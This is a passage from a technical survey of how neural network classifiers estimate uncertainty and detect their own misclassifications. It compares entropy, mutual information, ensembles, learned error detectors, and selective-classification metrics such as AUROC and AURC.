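Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and more training examples would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. $I$ is the mutual information between the label and the choice of model. It is zero when all the models give the same distribution, and it grows as they diverge.

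The table works through three images with two classes and two models:

| | Ambiguous | Disputed | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| MSP of the average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Total entropy | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Mean entropy (aleatoric) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
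| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Variance of the top class | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |

The MSP of the average is a confidence score, and the four rows below it are uncertainty functions. The last row is the dropout variance that Geifman and El-Yaniv tested, with the two models treated as two dropout runs. The MSP of the average and the total entropy are each the same for the ambiguous image and the disputed one, but the mutual information and the variance differ between them.

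The same table shows why mutual information alone may be a poor guide to errors. It is zero for both the ambiguous image and the clear one, but if the averaged probabilities are right, the classifier mislabels about 40% of images like the ambiguous one and 5% of images like the clear one.

### What the separation is good for

*JUCAL* (2026) describes a team deciding how to improve a model. Labelling more examples is more promising if epistemic uncertainty dominates, but if aleatoric uncertainty dominates, it is better to measure more about each case, such as by adding a blood test to a scan.

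In some experiments, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty behave as the theory intends. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of object detection in video, found a correlation between them of only 0.048 on one set of 2,878 detections and below 0.1 in absolute value throughout. Average epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.57 for the smallest detector in a family to 0.24 for the largest, while aleatoric uncertainty depended mainly on the dataset. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) followed a model that kept learning from a data stream. When the inputs abruptly moved to a new region, epistemic uncertainty rose briefly, then subsided as the model saw more examples. Aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels in the new region were noisy.

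Getting this information takes extra computation. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as one. Dropout avoids the extra training, but Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, needed 20 to 30 runs per patient before the average uncertainty settled. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, call deep ensembles the gold standard for performance but say they require a prohibitive amount of computation. They found that treating only the network's last layer as uncertain, which takes much less computation, often rivalled deep ensembles.

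Evidential deep learning uses only a single run. The network estimates its own epistemic uncertainty by outputting the parameters of a distribution over possible class probabilities. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) recounts critics' objection that this estimate may not vanish even with unlimited training data. In the *probly* benchmark on ImageNet, two evidential methods were consistently worse than an ordinary network at deciding which predictions to reject.

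### Confident errors

Dadalto and colleagues raise the main objection to entropy and the Gini measure, which is that both are very low for an overconfident prediction, even if it is wrong. If a network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 in a two-class problem, the entropy is 0.06 nats and the Gini value is 0.02. The MSP also fails on this prediction, so switching between these summaries of the softmax output does not help.

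Defenders of ensembles can reply that other models may not make the same mistake. For the disputed image above, model 1 alone gives the first class a probability of 0.95. If that class is wrong, model 1 has made a confident error, but averaging its output with model 2's lowers the confidence to 0.60. This doesn't require a separate epistemic score, because the MSP of the average already reflects the disagreement.

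The reply fails when the models make the same mistake. If the label of the "clear" image is actually the second class, both models are wrong with high confidence, and every score in the table suggests that the prediction is correct. Networks with the same design and training data can easily share such errors. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that scores based on disagreement can also fail because of overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data.

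Mutual information also doesn't reflect how serious an error is. The same paper compares two cases with a true severity grade of 3. The model classified one as grade 0, a dangerous miss, and the other as grade 2. Their mutual information was 0.024 and 0.027 respectively, so the worse error had the slightly lower score. Splitting the mutual information into a contribution from each class revealed different patterns for the two cases.

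### Matching the measure to the loss

The A and B example can make entropy look like a mistake, but it is the right measure for a different purpose. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, start from the loss that the user cares about and derive the uncertainty measure from it. Total uncertainty is then the loss that the model expects from its own averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss it would still expect if it learned the true class probabilities, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Each loss gives its own set of measures:

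| Loss | What it penalizes | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | A wrong top class | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ |
| Brier | Squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome | Gini measure of $\bar p$ |
| Log | A low probability for the true class | Entropy of $\bar p$ |

A is the riskier prediction for a user who only needs the top class to be right, but B is riskier for one who will use all four probabilities and measures their inaccuracy by log or Brier loss.

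The best order for accepting predictions is lowest expected loss first, as in Franc and colleagues' theorems. Hofman and colleagues prove this for the loss averaged over all coverages, where predictions accepted early count in more of the averages. With ten predictions, the first one accepted has a total weight of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10 \approx 2.93$, and the last has a weight of 0.1. When the loss is the error rate, this order is the ranking by the MSP of the averaged output. The largest probability is therefore the best score for finding errors under the theory of spread too, provided that the averaged probabilities reflect the true risks.

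Their definition of the curve also reverses the order. It sorts the predictions from most to least uncertain and then averages the losses at the front of the list, which belong to the predictions the system should reject. The proof uses the opposite order, so the result still holds. In an experiment with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, matching the uncertainty measure to the loss gave the best rejection order for all three losses, with the largest advantage for the zero-one loss.

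The proof also implies that neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty should be used alone as the rejection score. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the common practice of judging aleatoric and epistemic measures by how well they reject errors, since total uncertainty should be used for that task.

### Which part finds errors best

Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, tested this on Reddit comments that people had labelled using a set of 28 emotions. They kept a language model fixed and trained only a final linear layer on its features. Their own method was to sample 30 plausible versions of this layer, which they compared with 20 dropout runs and an ensemble of five layers. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures on the test set.

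| Method | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 0.683 | not applicable |
| Dropout | 0.679 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble | 0.679 | 0.526 |
| Inoshita and Ueno's method | 0.698 | 0.639 |

Total entropy was better than the epistemic part at detecting errors for every method. For dropout and the ensemble, the epistemic part was only slightly better than chance, and total entropy did no better than it did for a single layer. The design probably accounts for some of this. Fitting a linear layer to fixed features has essentially one best solution, so five separately trained layers end up close together and make similar predictions. The task also favours total entropy, because people often disagree about which emotion a comment expresses. This disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, which total entropy includes. The results come from one English dataset.

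Mosquera Rojas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that predicts two genetic markers and the grade of a brain tumour from MRI scans. They ran it with dropout on up to 235 test patients per task.

| Prediction | Error rate | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1p/19q co-deletion | 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Tumour grade | 29% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

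The last three columns are again AUROCs for failures. Epistemic uncertainty never detected failures better than total uncertainty, and it did much worse for the co-deletion, although that comparison is based on only about 23 errors. The two genetic markers have two classes each, so total entropy ranks patients exactly as the MSP of the averaged output would. Replacing dropout with an ensemble of five networks made no consistent difference. The size of a component also did not predict how useful it was. When the same network outlined the tumour, most of the uncertainty was epistemic, but the aleatoric part detected poor outlines just as well.

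*CUPID* (2026), however, estimated both parts with a single model and detected errors best with the aleatoric part on glaucoma images (AUROC 0.870) and with the epistemic part on a more varied set of skin lesions (0.855). *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found higher epistemic uncertainty where the model mislabelled parts of a scan, especially where it marked healthy tissue as a lesion. This shows that the epistemic part carries information about errors, but not that it carries more than total uncertainty does.

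These results are consistent if the best component of uncertainty depends on why a classifier fails. When the labels are clear and the inputs varied, most errors come from gaps in what the models have learned, and disagreement between models can find them. But disagreement misses errors that occur when classes overlap and all the models give similarly uncertain predictions. Total uncertainty is safer when it's unclear which situation applies.

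Epistemic uncertainty does better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and mixed the CIFAR-10 test images with images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Mutual information separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.860. The epistemic measure derived from the zero-one loss reached only 0.762, because it is zero whenever the models agree on the top class, however much their probabilities differ. On ImageNet, the *probly* benchmark likewise found that a single network was highly competitive at rejecting likely errors but clearly worse than ensembles at recognizing unfamiliar images.

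The evidence for epistemic uncertainty is mixed even for choosing which examples to label next, where the case for it seems strongest. Hofman and colleagues found that their zero-one version of it needed the fewest labels on several image datasets. In the later *probly* experiments on tabular data, total uncertainty consistently did better than epistemic uncertainty. When Inoshita and Ueno chose comments by mutual information, their classifier's accuracy was between 8% and 30%, compared with about 45% for choosing at random, because this method kept selecting comments that expressed rare emotions.

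## Scores trained to recognise errors

Entropy, mutual information and the MSP all come from networks trained only to predict the correct class. The usual training loss penalises confident errors, but it treats each example separately, so it never compares an error with a correct prediction. By the end of training, most networks also make far fewer errors on their training examples than on new ones, which leaves few errors for the loss to penalise. Several research groups have therefore built scores from records of a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions.

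The most direct design is a second classifier that labels each of the first classifier's predictions "right" or "wrong". *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) uses one as a baseline. A small neural network takes the first classifier's softmax outputs and learns from labelled examples whether each prediction was right. Although the first classifier's last-layer features contain more information, the network worked better with the softmax outputs, possibly because there were too few errors to learn from.

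### Predicting the probability of the true class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) uses the probability that the classifier gave to the true class as the training target, which is more detailed than a label of right or wrong. If a picture of a dog gets 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "ship", the MSP is 0.6 but the true-class probability is 0.3.

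The probability that the classifier gives the true class is a good target because a high or low enough value determines whether the prediction is right. If it is above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the prediction is right. If it is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, only values from 0.1 to 0.5 are ambiguous. At 0.4, for example, the prediction is right if the other classes share the remaining 0.6 evenly, but wrong if one of them has 0.5.

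The true class of a new image is unknown, so a second network, ConfidNet, learns to estimate the probability that the classifier assigns to that class. ConfidNet passes features from the fixed classifier through five further layers and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this score and the true-class probability. A second stage then adjusts a separate copy of the layers that compute the features, so the classifier's predictions never change.

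Corbière (2022), in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis, reports averages over five runs:

| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ConfidNet | AURC, MSP | AURC, dropout | AURC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits), small network | 97.3% | 97.9% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 92.9% | 93.2% | 0.56% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 92.1% | 1.27% | 1.33% | 1.18% |
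| CIFAR-100 | 85.9% | 87.2% | 11.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |

ConfidNet beats the MSP on every dataset, but by at most about one point of AUROC. On CIFAR-100, Monte Carlo dropout has a lower AURC than ConfidNet, although the thesis claims that ConfidNet beats the other methods in every setting. Most of this gap is due to dropout's more accurate predictions. It shrinks from 0.7 to 0.07 percentage points after subtracting from each method's AURC the value that a perfect ranking of the same predictions would give.

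ConfidNet roughly doubles the size of the system, so Corbière also compared it with the averaged output of two ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had an AUROC of 87.0% and the pair had 86.4%. On CIFAR-10 they were almost level, at 92.4% and 92.3%.

The target has a theoretical drawback. With unlimited data, minimising a squared difference gives the average target at each input, which here is

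$$\sum_k p(k \mid x)\,\hat p_k(x),$$

where $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the softmax output. If the two agree, this is the sum of the squared probabilities, or one minus the Gini measure. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would then share the Gini measure's fault of preferring a prediction of 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0 (a score of 0.50) to one of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15 (a score of 0.37). With right-or-wrong labels as the target, the method becomes loss regression, which would give the correct order.

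Any advantage of the true-class target must therefore come from learning more from limited data. The experiments fit this explanation. Corbière and colleagues compared targets on CIFAR-10 by the area under the precision-recall curve for errors (AUPR), which is high when the predictions flagged first are errors. The true-class target reached 49.9% and right-or-wrong labels 48.0%, compared with 45.4% for the MSP. The two targets differed by only 0.2 points in AUROC.

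### When the classifier makes few errors

Training a detector requires examples of the classifier's errors, and more accurate classifiers make fewer of them. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its 45,000 training images but only 66.0% of the 5,000 validation images, so it made about 2,000 errors on the training images and about 1,700 on the validation images. On MNIST, the classifiers were right on more than 97% of both training and validation images, so the 6,000 validation images contained fewer than 180 errors.

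Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on each kind of data. The table compares ConfidNet's AUPR for errors with the MSP's, both taken from their paper.

| Dataset | MSP | ConfidNet, training images | ConfidNet, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 37.7% | 57.3% | 33.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 35.1% | 43.9% | 34.2% |
| SVHN | 48.2% | 50.7% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.4% | 49.9% | 48.9% |
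| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 73.7% | 73.9% |

In three of the five rows, ConfidNet did worse than the MSP when it was trained on validation images. Using the training images avoids this, but only if the classifier still makes errors on them. If it fits them perfectly, a detector trained to predict whether the classifier is right has no errors to learn from, and the true-class probabilities may all be close to 1. Setting aside more images for the detector would help but would leave fewer for training the classifier.

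How much a detector can add also depends on the score it has to improve on. Rabanser and Papernot ran their test for ranking errors on car photographs, fitting the auxiliary model on a held-out 20% of the training data. The auxiliary model ranked predictions considerably better than the MSP of a single network, with or without temperature scaling, but improved little on an ensemble of five networks. The auxiliary model may have had too few errors to learn from, so such a failure doesn't prove that a score is optimal.

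### Correcting the MSP

A detector can also start from the MSP and learn only how to adjust it. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020) take this approach in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*. Their method, RED (residual-based error detection), assigns each labelled example a 1 if the prediction was right and a 0 if it was wrong, then subtracts the MSP to get a residual. If the MSP is 0.9, the residual is +0.1 for a right prediction and −0.9 for a wrong one.

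A Gaussian process then predicts the residual for new inputs. This statistical model bases each prediction on known examples with similar inputs and softmax outputs, and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose a new prediction has an MSP of 0.9, and similar predictions were right 70% of the time. The expected residual is $0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.3 \times 0.9 = -0.2$, so the corrected confidence score is 0.7. If there are no similar examples, the predicted residual is close to zero and the score stays near the MSP.

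Qiu and Miikkulainen compared eight methods on 125 datasets from the public UCI repository. Ranked by average precision at finding errors, RED had an average rank of 1.39, the MSP 2.93, entropy 3.47 and ConfidNet 6.13. RED was significantly better than the MSP on 87 datasets, significantly worse on none and not significantly different on 35. By AUROC, RED was significantly better on only 61 datasets, significantly worse on one and not significantly different on 60.

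ConfidNet ranked poorly in Qiu and Miikkulainen's study, though it did better in Corbière and colleagues' experiments. It also did worse than the MSP in Qiu and Miikkulainen's test on CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, where the average precision was 49.9% for RED, 47.1% for the MSP and 45.8% for ConfidNet. To make the comparison even, they gave every method the classifier's logits as input. This may have put ConfidNet at a disadvantage, because it normally uses richer features from an earlier layer.

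RED also needs errors to learn from, and Qiu and Miikkulainen say it cannot be used if the classifier is right on every training and validation example. But a few errors may be enough. RED's advantage over the MSP was largest on datasets with few errors, probably because it only has to learn a correction to the MSP and falls back on the MSP elsewhere.

### Learning which classes the network confuses

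Rel-U uses even less of the classifier than ConfidNet does, only its softmax outputs. Written out, its weighted sum over pairs of classes is

$$s_D(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} d_{ij}\,p_i(x)\,p_j(x),$$

where the matrix $D$ holds a weight $d_{ij}$ for each pair of classes. Dadalto and colleagues choose the weights to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\,E[s_D \mid \text{right}] - \lambda\,E[s_D \mid \text{wrong}],$$

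which makes the average uncertainty low for correct predictions and high for errors. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much the errors count. Weights can't be negative, the weight of a class with itself is zero, $d_{ij} = d_{ji}$, and a limit on the sum of the squared weights stops them from growing without bound.

This problem has an exact solution. Each weight multiplies a fixed number that depends only on the sample, so the objective is a weighted sum. To make it as small as possible within the limit, each weight should be proportional to how much it lowers the objective, or zero if it would raise it:

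$$d_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lambda\,E[p_i p_j \mid \text{wrong}] - (1-\lambda)\,E[p_i p_j \mid \text{right}]\big), \qquad i \neq j.$$

Fitting Rel-U therefore takes two averages and a subtraction for each pair of classes. If every pair of different classes has weight 1, the score is the Gini measure, $\sum_{i \neq j} p_i p_j = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, because the products $p_i p_j$ over all pairs, including $i = j$, add up to 1. Training therefore determines how far the weights depart from being equal.

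Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$ and the product of the probabilities for "cat" and "dog" averages 0.030 among errors and 0.004 among correct predictions. The weight for this pair is then 0.013 before rescaling. If the averages for "cat" and "ship" are 0.0015 and 0.0005, the weight is 0.0005. A prediction of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" has an uncertainty of $2 \times 0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.013 \approx 0.00026$, while a prediction of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "ship" has an uncertainty of 0.00024. Rel-U can therefore rank a very confident prediction as more doubtful than a much less confident one. Entropy and the Gini measure would rank these two predictions the other way round. But if the softmax gives all the probability to one class, every product is zero and no choice of weights can flag the prediction.

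Dadalto and colleagues say that hundreds or a few thousand labelled examples are enough. More examples generally helped, especially on CIFAR-100, as expected, because its hundred classes form 4,950 pairs, compared with 45 for ten classes.

The tests of Rel-U covered two networks, two CIFAR datasets and five training methods, for 20 settings in all. The measure was the share of errors accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions. Rel-U was the best of four scores in 11 settings and tied for best with DOCTOR, which uses the Gini measure, in three more. DOCTOR was best in two of the other six. ODIN, which combines temperature scaling with a small change to the image, was best in the remaining four, all of which used a training method called LogitNorm. The methods had similar AUROCs.

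Tuning explains part of Rel-U's results. For the main comparison, Dadalto and colleagues tuned a temperature and a small change to the image for both Rel-U and DOCTOR, and $\lambda$ for Rel-U. In a separate test with default settings, DOCTOR accepted fewer errors than Rel-U in all four combinations of network and CIFAR dataset, by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. On ImageNet, where the network was badly calibrated, Rel-U accepted 51.7% of errors and DOCTOR 76.0%. After the network was calibrated, Rel-U accepted 53.0% and DOCTOR 55.4%. Learned weights may therefore help most when the softmax outputs are poorly scaled, a problem that a fitted temperature can also largely fix.

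### Training the classifier and the selection rule together

ConfidNet, RED and Rel-U do not change the classifier's predictions. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, instead argue for training the classifier and the selection rule together. They compare the system to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions, each on a different topic. Studying only the five easiest topics should give a better grade than studying all ten. Similarly, a network that will make predictions for only 70% of inputs need not use its capacity on the other 30%.

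SelectiveNet has three outputs that share the same earlier layers. The first, $f$, is the classifier. The second, $g$, is a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the system should answer, so it is a confidence score. The third, $h$, is another classifier, which is used only in training. For a target coverage $c$, the loss is

$$\alpha\Big[\hat r(f,g) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, c - \hat\phi(g)\big)^2\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\hat r(h).$$

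The first term is the selective risk on the training data, with each example's loss weighted by $g$. Minimising this term alone would favour accepting only the easiest examples, so the second term penalises coverage $\hat\phi(g)$ below the target. With $\lambda = 32$, 70% coverage against an 80% target adds $32 \times 0.1^2 = 0.32$. The last term is the ordinary loss of $h$ on all the examples. Without it, the network would concentrate on a subset of the data before learning useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong subset. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\alpha$ to 0.5 throughout.

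Each target coverage requires its own trained network, and the coverage on new data can still differ from the target. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80% of test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this with a set of unlabelled images. For 70% coverage, they set the acceptance threshold so that 30% of these images score below it.

Deep Gamblers, another 2019 method, adds an extra class for abstaining, as self-adaptive training does. According to *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, its loss comes from the "doubling rate" of a gambler betting on a horse race. The classes are the horses, and the network divides its money between bets on them and a reserve. Training rewards growth in the gambler's wealth, so the network learns to hold money back when the winner is hard to predict. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) uses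 the probability of the extra class as an uncertainty function.

Huang and colleagues collected the published error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Coverage | MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |

At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.32% and the MSP's was 0.42%. Among 7,000 accepted test images, that is about 22 errors instead of 29.

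Joint training changes the classifier as well as the score, so these comparisons mix two effects. At full coverage, where nothing is rejected, Deep Gamblers has an error rate 0.67 points lower than the ordinary network's. At 95% coverage the gap is 1.06 points, so much of it could come from a more accurate classifier. SelectiveNet's error rate and standard deviation at full coverage are identical to the ordinary network's. They are apparently the ordinary network's own results, so the table doesn't show how accurate SelectiveNet's classifier would be if it rejected nothing.

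*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) proposes training a network with one of these methods, discarding the selection output or the extra class, and ranking the predictions by the classifier's own maximum softmax probability (MSP). This ranked them better than the selection mechanisms did. The paper concludes that the earlier gains came from training a classifier that generalizes better, so joint training may still be worthwhile for its accuracy.

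Dadalto and colleagues make a related criticism of studies that compare detectors on differently trained networks. Each result then depends on both the network and the detector, and the networks have different error rates, so nobody can tell which detector is best.

### Earlier copies of the network

Geifman and colleagues traced some ranking mistakes to the training process. They saved a copy of a CIFAR-100 network after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and measured how well each copy's MSP ranked the final network's predictions. They used the excess AURC, which is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking of the same predictions.

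The ranking of the 5,000 test images with the lowest confidence improved throughout training, and the last copy of the network ranked them best. The ranking of the 5,000 with the highest confidence improved until about epoch 130 and then got steadily worse, and the final network was one of the worst. Geifman and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. The network classified the most confident 1% of images correctly by about epoch 25, and the softmax scores of those images levelled off around epoch 80. Later training concentrates on the hard examples, whose loss is still large, and this disturbs the scores of the easy ones.

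They turned this finding into two algorithms, both of which output a confidence score. Pointwise early stopping uses labelled examples to choose a copy for each level of confidence:

1. Take the least confident examples, a third of the sample in their experiments.
2. Find the saved copy that ranks this group best, and store it with the group's highest score.
3. Remove the group and repeat with the remaining examples.

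A new input goes to the first group whose copy of the network gives it a score at or below that group's stored limit. Its confidence is that score plus the group's number, so inputs in later groups have higher confidence than those in earlier ones. The predicted class always comes from the final network.

Averaged early stopping is easier to set up and needs no extra labels. It averages the confidence in the final network's prediction over 10, 30 or 50 copies of the network, saved at even intervals from 40% of the way through training to the end. The table shows how much each algorithm reduced the excess AURC of the MSP.

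| Dataset | Pointwise | Averaged, 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.2% | 22.1% |
| SVHN | 9.4% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.3% | 4.9% |

These are relative reductions. On CIFAR-100, the excess AURC fell from 5.1% to 4.0%, and on ImageNet it fell from 10.0% to 9.5%. Averaging improved the score in 39 of 42 tests, which also covered dropout, ensembles and a score based on distances between features. The three exceptions all used only ten copies.

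Averaging many networks often helps regardless of why they differ, so the second column alone would be weak evidence for the explanation. The pointwise results are stronger evidence, because that algorithm uses a single copy for each input and still reduced the excess AURC by 18% on CIFAR-100. Neither version matched an ordinary ensemble, which had an excess AURC of 3.5% on that dataset. Averaging over saved copies of the ensemble's networks lowered this to 3.1%. Producing a single network's saved copies takes almost no extra computation, but scoring an image with 50 of them takes 50 runs.

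*Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) describes a later method that measures how much the saved copies' predictions disagree with the final model's. A high value suggests an error.

### Confident errors with unusual features

In 2026, Shin and Kim turned to errors that a system accepts without warning because the MSP is high. Their method, Canary, looks for a signal in the features that the MSP misses. Unlike ConfidNet, it does not learn from errors. It stores the features of correctly classified training images and tests whether a new image resembles them:

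1. Find the 512 directions in which the stored features vary most, and remove them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of 768 dimensions.
2. In the remaining dimensions, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among stored images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance into the share of correctly classified validation images that have a larger one, $s_r$. Convert the MSP in the same way into the share that have a lower one, $s_m$.
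4. Combine the two as $w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, where a higher value means more confidence.

Shin and Kim remove the main directions because the classifier has already used them to separate the classes. In their tests, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of the whole training set raised the AUROC of the distance by 5.6 points. When they combined the distance with the MSP, the gain was only about 0.2 points. A score that ranks predictions well on its own may therefore add almost nothing to the MSP.

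Labelled validation images determine the weight $w$, which ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. If an image has a middling MSP ($s_m = 0.5$) but lies further from its predicted class than 99% of correctly classified images ($s_r = 0.01$), a weight of 0.70 ranks it level with an image that has an ordinary distance and an MSP at the 9th percentile, while a weight of 0.95 lowers it only to the level of one with an MSP at the 41st percentile.

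Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images each, or 385 combinations. By excess AURC, Canary matched or beat the MSP in 382 of them and was the best of 20 scores in 308. By AUROC, it matched or beat the MSP in 379, and its largest loss was 0.02 percentage points. The average gains varied widely:

| Network | Excess AURC, MSP | Excess AURC, Canary | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Canary |
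|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 5.82% | 5.78% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.14% | 5.69% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 8.75% | 7.80% | 83.2% | 84.1% |

Canary helps most where the MSP is weak on ordinary validation images. Of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the better MSP gained 0.08 points of AUROC from Canary and the other gained 0.42. On CIFAR-100, Canary matched or beat the MSP in 136 of 150 tests, but another score had a higher average. The 19 scores compared with Canary on ImageNet included DOCTOR but not ConfidNet, RED or Rel-U, so the results don't show whether Canary is better than a score trained on errors.

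The figures also average over all errors, so they don't show how many confident errors Canary catches. Shin and Kim acknowledge that it will miss some. If a photograph of a bear has features entirely typical of apes, both the MSP and the distance will support the answer "ape".

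## How to measure whether a score finds errors

Qiu and Miikkulainen's RED was significantly better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on many more datasets when measured by average precision than by AUROC. Both results come from the same predictions, so whether one score finds errors better than another depends partly on the measure.

Chow's rule needs a score that gives the probability of error, while Geifman and El-Yaniv need only one that ranks the predictions. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the Brier score and the log-likelihood, two common tests of predicted probabilities, mix ranking with calibration and apply only to class probabilities, so neither works for a dropout variance or a distance between features. Every score ranks the predictions, so the measures below use only that ranking and a record of which predictions were wrong. In the ten-prediction example, the errors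 rank third, eighth and tenth in confidence.

### Pairs, precision and false positives

In the example, the AUROC for failures is 15/21, or 0.71, counting ties as half. A random score would get 0.5 on average. Reversing both the score and the label doesn't change the AUROC, because a correct prediction has higher confidence than an error exactly when the error has higher uncertainty. Reversing only the score gives one minus the AUROC, so 0.83 becomes 0.17 in an example from *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019).

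Average precision does depend on the direction. To compute it, go down the ranked list, note the share of positives so far each time a positive appears, and average these shares. With errors as the positives, the list starts from the least confident prediction:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{1} + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{3}{8}\right) \approx 0.68.$$

With correct predictions as the positives, it starts from the most confident one:

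$$\tfrac{1}{7}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{6}{7} + \tfrac{7}{9}\right) \approx 0.86.$$

The ranking is the same in both cases. In a large sample, a random ranking gets a value about equal to the share of positives, which here is 0.30 when errors are the positives and 0.70 when correct predictions are. Most classifiers are right far more often than they are wrong, so the version with correct predictions as positives is high even for a poor score.

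The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of negatives caught at the strictest threshold that still catches at least 95% of the positives. If correct predictions are the positives, the threshold in the example has to accept all seven, and it also accepts two of the three errors, or 67%. If errors are the positives, it has to flag all three, and it also flags five of the seven correct predictions, or 71%. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) labels errors 1 and correct predictions 0, unlike Dadalto and colleagues. Results at other thresholds don't affect the measure, so the 67% would not change if the confident error ranked first instead of third.

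### The area under the risk-coverage curve

The AURC averages the selective risk over all coverages. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

The ten selective risks in the example average 0.187. A random ranking has an expected risk of 0.30, the classifier's error rate, at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also 0.30. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses this value as its baseline.

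A perfect ranking doesn't reach zero, because the system has to accept the errors eventually. If the classifier makes $m$ errors in $n$ predictions, the lowest possible value is

$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{j}{n-m+j},$$

which is $(1/8 + 2/9 + 3/10)/10 \approx 0.065$ in the example. Geifman and colleagues subtract this optimum to get the excess AURC, here 0.122. They reason that no score for the same classifier can do better than the optimum, so subtracting it should allow meaningful comparisons across problems.

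They also approximate the optimum by $\hat r + (1-\hat r)\ln(1-\hat r)$, where $\hat r = m/n$ is the error rate. For a network with a 29% error rate on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, the sum and the approximation both give 0.048. For ten predictions, the approximation gives 0.050 instead of 0.065, so the sum should be used for small samples. Jaeger and colleagues print two versions of a formula for the excess AURC, with opposite signs before the logarithmic term. Both leave out the first $\hat r$. For the ten predictions, they give −0.063 and 0.436, while the correct value is 0.122.

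Excess AURC still depends on the classifier's accuracy even after the optimum is subtracted, as Galil and colleagues showed. Under the approximation above, a random score has an expected excess AURC of $-(1-\hat r)\ln(1-\hat r)$, which is 0.25 at a 30% error rate and 0.049 at a 5% error rate. A random score on the more accurate classifier would therefore look better than the fairly useful score in the example.

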